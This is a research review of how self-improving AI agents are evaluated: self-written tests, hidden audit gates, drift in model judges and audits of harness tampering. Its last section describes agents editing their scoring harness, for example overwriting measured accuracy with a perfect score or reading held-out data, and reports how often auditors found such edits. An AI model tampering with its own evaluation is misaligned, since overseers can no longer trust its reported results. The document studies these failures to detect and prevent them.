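Each run starts with the model's first set of tests and a weak policy. The policy is ordinary code that reads the state of the game and chooses the next move. In each of ten rounds, the model edits both the tests and the policy, and its self-score is usually the share of tests that the policy passes. Weng's *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026) calls this general approach heuristic learning, in which a coding agent improves a program by studying its failures and editing its rules, without training a neural network.

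The harness also measures true performance, which the model never sees. For the main results, the final policy plays 30 complete games, six on each of five random seeds. Guo and colleagues tested seven models this way on five games (Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man), giving 35 model-game pairs.

In all 35 pairs, the final self-score was at least 0.70. Yet 15 of the final policies scored below a random player. Six of those scored −21 on Pong, which means they lost every point.

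A model can get this result without cheating, because its policy and tests can share a mistake. For instance, it might test that the paddle in Breakout moves toward the ball, and write a policy that passes but always gets there a moment too late.

### Failing to find a good policy, and failing to keep one

Guo and colleagues distinguish two failures that look the same in the agent's scores on its own tests. In a failure to discover, the agent never finds a useful policy, but it already scores close to perfect on its tests, so they give it no direction for further search. In a failure to retain, the agent finds a useful policy and later edits it away, while the tests change to suit the new policy.

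One Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows the second failure. True performance reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The self-test pass rate stayed near 1.00 throughout, so it gave the loop no basis for choosing the 18.1-point policy over the 7.5-point one. Weaker models tended to damage strategies they had partly worked out. Stronger models were more stable, but their tests still did not accurately predict how the policy would perform in the hidden evaluation.

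Part of any fall from a peak score comes from the optimizer's curse, because picking the highest-scoring round favors lucky scores, just as picking the highest-scoring variant does. For this reason, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), a paper on how to evaluate Atari agents, recommends a second, independent evaluation at the peak.

### How much of the gap comes from a changed game?

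The hidden evaluation also changed how the games behaved, in ways the agents could not observe. For example, it used sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the player's previous move instead of using the new one. Even a perfect test of play in the ordinary game could therefore give a different score from the hidden evaluation.

Adding randomness to a test can change scores a lot. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* compares agents with and without a 25% chance, at each step, that the game repeats the previous move. On the game Asterix, an algorithm called the Brute, which memorises successful sequences of moves, fell from 6,909 points to 308. DQN, a neural network that reacts to what is on the screen, only fell from 3,501 to 3,123. Coding agents can produce memorised routes too. In one of Weng's unattended runs, an agent scored 400 points on Montezuma's Revenge by following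 an essentially fixed route of 86 scripted moves.

Still, sticky actions are a fairly reasonable thing to test. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the documentation for the standard Atari software, the default rate is 25% because that was the highest at which human play-testers noticed no lag. A policy that really follows the ball should mostly cope with them. The hidden evaluation stayed the same from round to round, so it alone cannot explain why a policy's score fell from 17.6 to 7.5. It could contribute if the edits improved play in the ordinary game but made the policy more fragile. Scoring every version in both the ordinary and the altered game would separate the two effects.

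Evidence from ordinary software suggests that the problem would persist even if the agents knew all the requirements. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, build software features in stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. The agents received a written specification for each stage and could run their own tests, but never learned the results of the hidden tests. These agents were not improving themselves, so the study is only a check on how reliable their tests were.

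About 74% of stages ended with the agent's last test passing. Of those, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. The best agent, Opus 5.5, passed the hidden tests in 68.6% of stages where its own last test passed and 68.1% of stages where that test failed. A passing self-test was even less reliable in stages that followed a failed one, and only 24.5% of the stages that ended with one passed the hidden tests.

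The hidden tests seem to have been fair. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages that started from sound code and in which the agent's own tests passed and seemed to cover every requirement, yet the hidden tests failed. In 34 stages, a specification explicitly stated the first expectation the code failed to meet. In the other 26, it followed from the specifications or the existing code. The agents had often tested the right feature but expected the wrong answer.

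These figures describe only the last test result in each stage. The tests may well have helped earlier by exposing bugs that the agent then fixed. Once the agent has fixed every problem its tests can find, though, a pass gives it little information about the problems that remain. When the last test failed, agents dismissed the failure as unrelated to their changes or older than them in 321 of 367 cases. They had checked this in only 23 of those 321 cases, by running the same test on the stage's starting code.

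### Why stricter self-tests did not help

Guo and colleagues tried to stop the agent from making its tests easier with a condition called monotone, which checks whether the agent has visibly weakened them. Another condition, called discriminative, requires each new policy to beat a trivial baseline on the agent's own tests. On Breakout, each rule produced a lower average than no rule for four of the six models, while final self-scores stayed between 0.78 and 1.00. With three runs per model, this is weak evidence that the rules did harm, but they clearly did not close the gap.

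The monotone rule fails because a test suite can grow without covering anything new. Suppose every test starts the ball in the middle of the screen. The agent can add a hundred more such tests without breaking the rule, and none would detect a policy that misses balls near the wall.

*VerifierBench* (2026) describes the same weakness in programs that agents write to check solutions to software tasks. Some of these checkers imposed a condition that the task did not justify, such as requiring a fix to be in a particular file. The agents tested their checkers, but in eight of the 16 cases examined they tried only solutions that met the unjustified condition, which *VerifierBench* calls confirmatory self-testing. More tests of this kind would not expose the mistake. Invalid solutions would not expose it either, because a checker can reject them for the wrong reason and still appear correct.

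The discriminative rule makes the wrong comparison. If the current policy scores 20 points and a trivial baseline scores 1, a damaged policy that scores 5 still beats the baseline. An acceptance gate should check whether the new policy is better than the one it would replace.

Researchers knew that self-written tests were a weak point before anyone used them in this kind of loop. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that bias in such tests made self-debugging inconsistent between basic and competition-level programming problems.

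### A limit on what any gate can do

Guo and colleagues also give a bound on how well a gate can work if self-written tests are its only evidence. It uses a standard argument from statistics. Suppose each proposed change is either harmful or beneficial, and let $H$ and $B$ be the probability distributions of the test results in those two cases. A gate accepts the change whenever the results fall in some set $A$. Its false acceptance rate, the share of harmful changes it lets through, is $H(A)$. Its false rejection rate, the share of beneficial changes it blocks, is $1 - B(A)$. Adding them gives

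$$\text{false acceptances} + \text{false rejections} = 1 - \big(B(A) - H(A)\big)$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities that they give to any one set of results:

$$\mathrm{TV}(H,B) = \max_A \,|B(A) - H(A)|$$

No choice of $A$ can make $B(A) - H(A)$ larger than this, so

$$\text{false acceptances} + \text{false rejections} \;\geq\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(H,B)$$

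The best possible gate reaches the limit by accepting exactly the results that are more likely after a beneficial change than after a harmful one. If harmful and beneficial changes produce each test result equally often, the distance is 0 and the two error rates add up to at least 100%, so no gate can do better than a coin flip.

Suppose 95% of beneficial changes and 90% of harmful ones get a perfect self-score. The distance between the two score distributions is 0.05. A gate that requires a perfect score blocks 5% of the beneficial changes and lets through 90% of the harmful ones, so the two error rates add up to 95%. A different pass mark can lower one error rate by raising the other, but their sum can't go below 95%.

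The FeatureArc results imply that roughly 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests had ended with a passing self-test, as had roughly 70% of the stages that failed. A gate that accepted work whenever the self-test passed would have accepted about 70% of the bad work and rejected about 23% of the good. For comparison, *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) reports the error rates of several ways to check an airline customer-service agent.

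| What the gate relies on | False acceptances | False rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own last test (calculated from FeatureArc) | 70% | 23% | 93% |
| A language model judging the airline agent | 10% | 21% | 31% |
| A match with reference actions for the airline task | 21% | 12% | 33% |
| Approving everything | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The rows come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. The language model's figures come from only 80 attempts at 20 tasks, and all four of its false acceptances were on the same task. Every row measures whether a piece of work succeeded, which is a simpler question than whether one version is better than another.

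The bound allows for useful self-written tests. A good test suite would give very different results for harmful and beneficial changes, so the distance would be large. Whether agents write such suites is an empirical question. If a suite is poor, the bound rules out making up for it by interpreting the results more cleverly, because the suite doesn't contain the information the gate needs.

### SEAL: a hidden comparison with the current version

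Guo and colleagues' remedy, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL), adds that information from outside. The agent still edits its policy and tests. The harness then runs a fixed audit on both the new policy and the incumbent, the version currently in use. The agent can't read or write the audit, and it receives only the harness's decision to accept or reject the change. If the new policy is clearly worse, the harness keeps the incumbent and everything that belongs to it. The final measurement uses a different hidden set from the audit.

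Keeping a complete copy matters because an agent may not be able to reconstruct what it has overwritten. Wang and Qi tested this with changes to an agent's instructions. When they restored a saved copy, the agent's results on a set of test tasks returned to normal, apart from the usual variation between runs. When the system instead wrote a new edit to undo the change, outcomes on 16% of tasks still differed by more than that variation.

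On Breakout, SEAL produced a higher average than the unprotected loop for all six models. For Gemini-3-Flash, the average rose from 7.9 to 30.0. Guo and colleagues also ran four models on each of three other games, and SEAL did better in nine of those 12 comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. Both ties were on Pong, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 lost every point with or without SEAL, because a gate can protect a good policy only after the system has found one.

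To test whether secrecy mattered, Guo and colleagues ran the same audit but told the agent its numerical scores after a rejection. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7, but this drop is probably exaggerated because it is the largest of the six models' differences. SEAL did better than the version with revealed scores for five of the six models and no worse for the sixth. A one-bit answer gives the agent much less information about the audit than a score does, so the audit is harder to fit.

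All these scores are low for Breakout. Weng reports that a coding agent using GPT-5.4 wrote a Breakout policy that reached the maximum of 864 points. That agent received the game's real score after each trial, and the evaluation conditions also differed, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that SEAL mainly helped agents keep modest policies.

### How much of the gain comes from the hidden audit?

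SEAL changes two things at once. It adds a hidden audit, and it keeps the old version whenever it rejects a new one. The Breakout averages also leave open how many proposals each loop made. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller Breakout experiment with equal numbers of proposals and a third kind of loop, which also kept the old version after a rejection but used the agent's own tests to decide. These are the final true scores:

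| Model | No gate | Self-written tests with rollback | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

Rollback with self-written tests achieved about 80% of SEAL's average gain over the unprotected loop. The hidden audit added another 1.5 points on average, but nothing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Gemini gained only 10.9 points from SEAL here, about half the 22.1 points it gained in the main Breakout results.

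All three kinds of loop found policies of similar quality, with average peaks between about 14 and 16 points. The loops without rollback then lost 6.9 points from their peaks on average, while the two kinds with rollback lost half a point or less. SEAL's benefit in this experiment came almost entirely from not overwriting good policies.

It is less clear why rollback worked so well with tests that seemed to carry so little information. Perhaps the tests were better at comparing two policies than at measuring either one. Or perhaps most late edits were harmful, so rejecting edits at random would also have prevented some of the damage. A control that randomly rejected the same number of edits would help distinguish these explanations. With MiniMax-M2.7, the self-written tests rejected nothing, and the final score was almost the same as with no gate.

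Another option is to freeze machine-written tests before the agent makes its change. *Small but Mighty* (2026) tried this on edits to a small coding agent's harness, generating a test suite once from the original code and running it on the edited versions. The generated suite rejected 59.9% of the edits meant to change the code's behaviour, while the project's existing tests rejected 25.3%. The generated suite also rejected 4.0% of the edits meant to leave behaviour unchanged. An agent can't weaken frozen tests as it edits. But the suite flags changes in behaviour even when they are improvements, so its results alone can't determine which edits to keep.

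The SEAL experiments used small samples. With three runs on each side, every SEAL run would beat every unprotected run by luck once in 20 times, and many results were less clear than that. On Ms. Pac-Man, Gemini averaged 1,572 points without SEAL and 1,713 with it, while the unprotected runs differed from one another by about 3,300 points. The ranges of scores with and without SEAL are clearly separate in only three of the eight comparisons on Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison. SEAL beat the unprotected loop for all six models on Breakout, which would happen about once in 64 times if SEAL made no difference. We still don't know how large the benefit is, or how much of it requires a hidden audit.

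The audit can be wrong too. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SEAL accepted an update that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered true performance from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later proposals, which scored between 5.7 and 8.0 on the audit. This prevented later losses but kept the worse policy in place, so the run ended at 13.8, compared with 12.2 for the unprotected run that Guo and colleagues show beside it.

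Small losses can also accumulate, because SEAL rejects only clear regressions and each accepted version becomes the next incumbent. If the gate allows a drop of 2 points, ten updates that each lose 1.5 points will all pass, and the final version will be 15 points worse than the first. *HarnessX* (2026) had a similar problem. It evolves agent harnesses and rejects any edit that breaks a task the system had already solved. On one benchmark, five edits of the same type passed the gate while interactions between them built up unnoticed. A sixth edit then caused a 14.0% drop, although no single edit had broken the rule. Comparing each candidate with a much older version as well as the incumbent would make a slow decline easier to catch.

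## Why do model judges drift, and can a judge change without drifting?

A model judge's standard depends on the model's weights, its instructions and the conversation in which it sees the work. A change in any of these can shift the standard, a problem known as evaluator drift. The standard is also harder to inspect than a self-written test suite, where anyone can see which tests changed between rounds.

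A judge that never changes can also mislead a loop. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes drift from selection distortion, which a fixed but biased judge can cause. If a judge gives long answers higher scores, the loop will favour longer answers and the scores will rise, even though the judge's standard hasn't changed.

### Why a model overrates its own work

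The simplest reason model judges drift is that the judge can share a mistake with the writer, the same problem that weakens self-written tests. Such a judge would also approve that mistake in anyone else's work.

Models also tend to prefer familiar text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews two 2024 papers on this. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and they linked this ability to a preference for that writing. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri traced the preference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Models gave higher scores to more predictable text, and a model's own writing is usually predictable to it. A judge can therefore favour its own writing without recognising it. Later work found that models also favour text from others in the same family, which matters for laboratories that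 use their own models as raters. The preference isn't always an error, since a strong model's answers may be better.

In their own experiments, Khullar and colleagues isolate a third cause, which they call self-attribution bias. They had models rate the same work in three formats. In the baseline, the work appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied. In the other two, the model rated the work in the same response that produced it or in the next turn.

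Khullar and colleagues had models rate whether GPT-5's patches for SWE-bench were correct. They measured the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Rater | Format | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | New conversation | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Following turn | 0.92 |
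| GPT-5 | Same response | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Following turn | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Same response | 0.99 |

GPT-5 ranked about 1 pair of patches in 100 wrongly when it rated them in a new conversation, and about 11 in 100 when it rated each patch as it wrote it. The inflation in ratings was larger for broken patches than for working ones. The bias appeared only in "on-policy" ratings, where a model rates its own fresh output, and not in "off-policy" ratings, where the work comes from elsewhere. The off-policy results also used a different rater, so they don't by themselves prove that authorship matters. But when Khullar and colleagues compared many pairs of models, the bias was again strongest where a model rated its own patches.

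Telling a model that it had written a patch usually changed its rating of the patch by less than half a point out of ten. The position of the work in the conversation mattered much more. In one setting, the position made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. Giving the model more room to reason did not consistently help.

Developers can avoid this bias by copying the work into a new conversation before asking for a rating. They may not realise they need to, because they often test judges on stored examples from other sources, where the bias is weak or absent. A new conversation doesn't correct shared mistakes or a preference for familiar text.

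### When the judge changes with the writer

These biases can become drift when training changes the judge. In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself and trains on the resulting preferences. The trained model then writes and judges answers in the next round. In a later version, called meta-rewarding training, the model also assesses its own judgments.

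If a judge has bad preferences, training can teach them to the writer. *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* gives the example of a grader that picks the longer answer over the better one. Its method rewards a critique when it helps another agent improve a solution, and the paper reports consistent gains over self-rewarding baselines. This makes the judge more useful than one that only approves answers, but the method has no outside judge or known answers to expose a mistake that all the agents share.

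In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) studied the problem in four small coding models. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a gate selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. Some runs had no gate, and others used a fixed external rule, such as requiring that the program compile. In the rest, the model scored 20,000 of its own programs and kept the top quarter. One of these self-gates favoured programs with low perplexity, and the other compared how likely the model was to label a program "good" or "bad".

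Song and colleagues also prove when such a gate becomes useless. Suppose the model writes program $c$ for task $x$ with probability $p(c \mid x)$, and the gate accepts it with probability $r(x,c)$. The accepted programs then have the distribution

$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\,r(x,c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)\,r(x,c')}$$

If the gate gives the same acceptance probability to every program the model is likely to write for a task, $r$ cancels and $q = p$. Training on accepted programs is then the same as training on all of them. This holds whether the gate accepts everything or rejects half the programs at random.

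Song and colleagues report that the good-or-bad gate moved toward this state, with acceptance scores rising while benchmark results fell. In the fifth round with Qwen2.5-Coder, only 32.0% of the programs that passed a self-gate ran successfully, compared with 33.4% with no gate and 89.8% with the compile check. By this measure the self-gate had stopped filtering. Yet the self-gates often had the best final results on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems (percentages solved):

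| Model | Before training | No gate | Best external gate | Best self-gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model got much worse with every gate. On a second benchmark, MBPP+, these self-gates beat both alternatives only for SantaCoder. The differences between gates may also be mostly noise. When Song and colleagues used an accurate external gate, the model kept 23% of its original score on HumanEval, an earlier version of HumanEval+. It kept 4% when they randomly flipped 5% of the gate's decisions, but 26% when they flipped 20%.

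Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external verification, but their results are stronger evidence that these models deteriorate when they train on their own output. The external checks were weak, since a program can compile and still give the wrong answer. Adding 5% freshly verified programs to the training data did not help either. The model kept 18% of its original score with them and 25% without them.

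### How a laxer judge raises the score

A small change in leniency can look like a useful improvement. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good work and 40% of bad work, and 72.7% of the system's work is good. The judge reports a pass rate of

$$0.95 \times 0.727 + 0.40 \times 0.273 \approx 0.80$$

Now the judge becomes laxer and passes 60% of bad work. The reported rate rises to 85.5%, although the work is exactly the same.

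People can correct for this if they have an anchor set, a small set of items with trusted labels. Running the judge on the anchor set gives estimates of $s$, the share of good work it passes, and $f$, the share of bad work it passes. If $q$ is the reported pass rate and $p$ is the true share of good work, then $q = sp + f(1-p)$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the example, the corrected score is $(0.80 - 0.40)/0.55 \approx 0.727$ with the old judge and $(0.8545 - 0.60)/0.35 \approx 0.727$ with the laxer judge, so the false gain disappears.

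An out-of-date correction can be worse than none. With the old judge's error rates, the formula corrects the new score of 85.5% to 82.6%. The apparent gain is then almost 10 points, compared with 5.5 points for the uncorrected scores.

The formula also works only if the judge can tell good work from bad. As $s$ and $f$ get closer, the denominator approaches zero, so small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the answer. If they are equal, the pass rate contains no information about quality and the formula is undefined.

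Even a fairly good judge needs many trusted labels. With 50 good and 50 bad anchor items, the uncertainty in the original judge's two error rates gives the corrected figure a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Scoring more of the system's work will not reduce that error. An anchor set of that size can catch a large drift but can't confirm a gain of 2 or 3 points.

The problem is harder when the anchor items don't resemble the work the judge now scores. Khullar and colleagues found that a judge can have a low error rate on another model's patches and a higher one on its own. An improvement loop can also raise the error rate without changing the judge. If the loop keeps whatever the judge passes, its bad outputs will increasingly be the kind this judge misses. Someone outside the loop therefore has to keep labelling recent outputs.

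If the judge has the same error rates on two versions, the correction rescales their scores in the same way and leaves their order unchanged. It can show that a gain is smaller or larger than it looked, but it won't fix the choice if the acceptance gate picked the wrong version.

### A better system or a laxer judge?

Saved work offers another way to check a gain. Suppose the old version of a system scored 60, and the new version scores 74 after someone has replaced the judge. Having each judge score both sets of saved outputs might give these results:

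| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old work | 60 | 70 |
| New work | 62 | 74 |

The reported gain of 14 points is the difference between the top left number and the bottom right one, so it combines a change in the system with a change in the judge. The old judge scored the new work only 2 points higher than the old work. The other 12 points arise because the new judge scored the new work higher than the old judge did.

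The improvement is 4 points under the new judge. The table doesn't show why the judges disagree by 2 points. The new judge may detect an improvement that the old one missed, or the new system may have learned to exploit the new judge. Trusted labels on some of the new work would help tell which.

This check takes little effort, but the developers have to prepare for it by saving the original outputs, because running an old version again would add random variation. They also have to keep the old judge's instructions and settings, and access to its model. If a provider withdraws that model, the developers can still score the old work with the new judge, which in this example gives the 4-point comparison.

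Rescoring will not reveal a bias that both judges share, so it helps to also check with a judge that was not used in the loop. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a loop that uses feedback from Gemini-3-Flash to improve an agent's instructions for writing reviews. When GPT-5.4-mini graded freshly written reviews, the average score still rose from 0.58 to 0.74, close to the 0.78 for expert-curated instructions. The gain was therefore not just an artifact of Gemini's grading, though two language models may share some biases.

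### Should the judge stay fixed?

These complications make a frozen judge attractive. Its scores remain comparable from round to round, which SEAL depends on when it applies the same hidden audit to every proposal. A judge that doesn't train with the writer can't adopt the writer's new habits. In *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't use an anchor set despite its name, a separate language model supervises another model's self-training by commenting on each stage. On a benchmark of resistance to reward hacking, one 8-billion-parameter model scored 34.1% after ordinary self-training, 43.9% with only a fixed safety prompt, and 73.2% with the supervisor. With the supervisor, its coding score was slightly lower, at 64.6% instead of 65.5%.

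The argument against freezing a judge is that the system eventually outgrows it. In a blog post about the Red Queen Gödel Machine, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe long runs that stalled under a fixed evaluator once every candidate looked about equally good. Score differences at that point are mostly noise. The system also has unlimited time to find a fixed judge's weaknesses.

Letting the judge change freely is no better, since a loop can then raise its score by choosing a more lenient judge. Iacob and colleagues accept this objection, so as a compromise they replace the judge only at set times and choose the replacement by its performance on trusted labels.

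### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its judge

The search runs in stretches called epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen judge scores all the agents that need it, so their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search produces new judges, which the system tests on an anchor set. This set contains real accept-or-reject decisions when the task is judging papers, and human grades for answers to Olympiad problems when the task is grading proofs.

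At the end of the epoch, the current judge competes with its challengers on the anchor set. The system compares a cautious estimate of each judge's accuracy instead of its raw score. For a judge with $S$ correct and $F$ incorrect verdicts, this estimate is a low percentile, such as the 5th, of the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+F)$$

A judge that gets 9 out of 10 items right has a 5th percentile of about 0.64, while one that gets 40 out of 50 right has about 0.69. The second judge is chosen despite its lower raw accuracy, because 10 items are weak evidence. Comparing 5th percentiles protects against a challenger that got lucky on a few tests, but it doesn't establish that the chosen judge is better. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of a judge's exact accuracy on the full anchor set, a replacement can still be up to $2\eta$ less accurate than the judge it replaces. For example, estimates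 that are off by up to 5 percentage points allow a loss of up to 10 points.

When a challenger wins, the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge. It keeps the agents and their work, and the new judge rescores old work only when the search returns to it. Without this deletion, the search would compare scores based on different standards. Iacob and colleagues tested a version that kept the old scores, and its ranking of agents hardly changed after the judge changed.

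Rescoring costs money, so the judge is replaced less often as the search goes on. If each interval between replacements is twice as long as the last, a search with 1,000 evaluations needs at most about 2,000 rescorings. Replacing the judge and rescoring everything after each evaluation would take about 500,000.

The most reliable results come from coding, where ordinary tests can measure the final agent. On DeepSWE, the Red Queen coder solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with fixed evaluation. The difference was smaller on Polyglot, 71.7% against 69.9%, but the Red Queen search used fewer tokens. In both cases, the changing judge provided a second signal alongside the tests.

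Paper writing is harder to assess because only other model judges scored the results. These are the percentages of papers that each reviewer accepted:

| Reviewer | Writer from fixed-judge search | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Red Queen writer, about five times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| DGM-H | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| HGM-H | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| Red Queen's own reviewer | 10 | 29 | 31 |
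| Average | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

Without the Red Queen's own reviewer, the average at similar cost still rises from about 26% to 42%. But the reviewers disagree enormously about the same papers, and their average does not measure scientific quality. The comparison search also used the Sakana reviewer as its fixed judge, which accepts 1% of papers and so gives a search very little information about which papers are better. The result may therefore reflect the choice of judge rather than a problem with freezing one. Freezing one of the later Red Queen reviewers from the start would be a useful control.

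In proof writing, the choice of graders changes which system scores higher. On a scale from 0 to 7, a panel of three graders gave the best Red Queen prover an average of 4.33 and a hand-built system 4.07. Without the Red Queen's own grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. These figures imply that the Red Queen's grader gave the prover about 4.9. That higher score could reflect favouritism, but the grader also agreed best with human grades and may have detected something the others missed. With standard errors of about 0.4, the difference could also be chance.

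Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct a known bias toward AI-written papers, which one reviewer accepted at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Whenever a new reviewer took over, the system collected the AI-written papers the old one had accepted and from then on rewarded reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 29 to 31% of the AI-written papers and 32% of the papers in the anchor data.

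Equal acceptance rates may not be fair, though. No one had established that the AI-written papers deserved rejection, so the system may have penalised good ones. The new reviewer was also too harsh on the anchor papers, half of which had originally been accepted. It matched about 80% of the original decisions, but a more lenient reviewer was more accurate.

The anchor set prevents drift that its labels can reveal, but it also limits what the judge can learn. If conferences tended to reward fashionable topics, a judge that matched their decisions more closely would learn to reward those topics too. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that trusted labels tie the judge to what those labels can measure. They suggest using the anchor set as a guardrail and adding other goals, but those goals need their own justification, as the treatment of AI-written papers shows.

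### A judge built from ten trusted examples

*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Double Ratchet, a system that improves an agent's reusable skills and the metric that scores them at the same time. It starts with only ten trusted labels, which matters because such labels are expensive.

The metric combines small detectors, each of which looks for a particular flaw. A search adds, revises and removes detectors so that the combined score agrees with the ten trusted examples. Ten examples are too few to measure accuracy precisely, since a judge that is right on nine of them could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The search therefore also uses agreement among detectors on unlabelled work, and a separate anchor set, which the search never reads, serves as an audit. People can inspect each detector, which they can't do with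 the reasons behind a single score from a language model.

Zhang and colleagues tested Double Ratchet on programming, database queries and report writing. They compared it with the same skill-improving loop guided by known answers or, where there were none, by the best available rubric. On held-out tasks, Double Ratchet's evolved metric led to 88 to 110% of the improvement that loop achieved.

This result depended on the trusted examples. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards based on them, the search settled on a detector that did no useful checking. Removing the process for managing and retiring detectors did not have this effect. Agreement on unlabelled work is evidently not enough, since detectors can agree perfectly by approving everything.

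The safeguards didn't catch every problem. In report writing, an independent judge revealed that the evolved skills were exploiting the rubric. Adding one detector fixed this, and a task-aware judge then preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. Report writing had no known answers to check against, so confidence in this last result also depends on trust in the outside judge.

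## What happens when the system can alter its own scoring code?

When a judge drifts, the harness around it usually still runs the judge, computes the average and saves it correctly. A self-improving system that can edit its harness may change any of those steps. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang et al.) describes a harness change in which most of the edits are harmless, but two lines replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score just before the harness saves it. A better judge would not fix this, because the harness discards its verdict.

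Wang and colleagues looked for such edits in the published runs of five systems. They count an edit as "tampering" if it breaks any of seven conditions that a trustworthy harness has to meet, whether or not it raises the score.

### Where tampering happens and what it breaks

Each finding has two labels. The first is which of the harness's five jobs the edit affects. Execution runs a version of the system, evaluation turns its output into scores, and selection decides which versions to keep. Recording saves versions, results and decisions, and propagation passes versions, records or memory on to later rounds.

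The second label is the condition, or obligation, that the edit breaks (the examples are invented):

| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the claim people make from it | A measure of speed stands in for correctness |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what it represents | The saved accuracy differs from the computed one |
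| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows its set procedure | The harness skips a required scoring step |
| Authorization and access | The system stays within its permitted boundary | The agent reads held-out data |
| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files keep their contents | A protected test changes |
| Provenance | A result belongs to the right version, run and source | One version gets credit for another's result |
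| Completeness | Every required item is present | Failed tasks are missing from the average |

The two-line edit changes the number after scoring, so it breaks representational fidelity in recording, and making the scoring program read-only would not have prevented it. An auditor can assign both labels, "representational fidelity" and "recording", by comparing the code before and after a change, without guessing why the system made it.

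### Testing the auditors with planted edits

Real harness changes come without trusted labels, so Wang and colleagues made their own test. They took recorded changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, HyperAgents and AFlow, a system that searches for better agent workflows, and had GPT-5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each change. Each pair contains a tampering edit and a harmless edit at the same location, with the same apparent purpose. An auditor therefore can't do well by flagging every edit that touches the scoring, or every edit that looks like Sol's work.

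In the easier of two tasks, the auditor judges a marked piece of code, and the best models were right about 90% of the time. The harder task is closer to real auditing, because the auditor has to find the tampering in a whole change. These are some of the results on the harder task, from a test set of about 1,800 samples:

| Auditor | Tampering edits found | Harmless planted edits flagged | Cost of the test |
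|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

The small Qwen model found most of the tampering only because it flagged nearly everything. Wang and colleagues chose Luna to audit the real runs, mainly for its price.

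### What the audit found in real runs

Luna reported tampering in every system. An iteration here is one round of the system's own improvement loop.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
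| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

ScientistOne, an automated research system, is a boundary case because its agents edit the task workspace and shared settings, but it doesn't rewrite its own harness. ADAS has no figure in the last column because its published files don't record which agent came from which.

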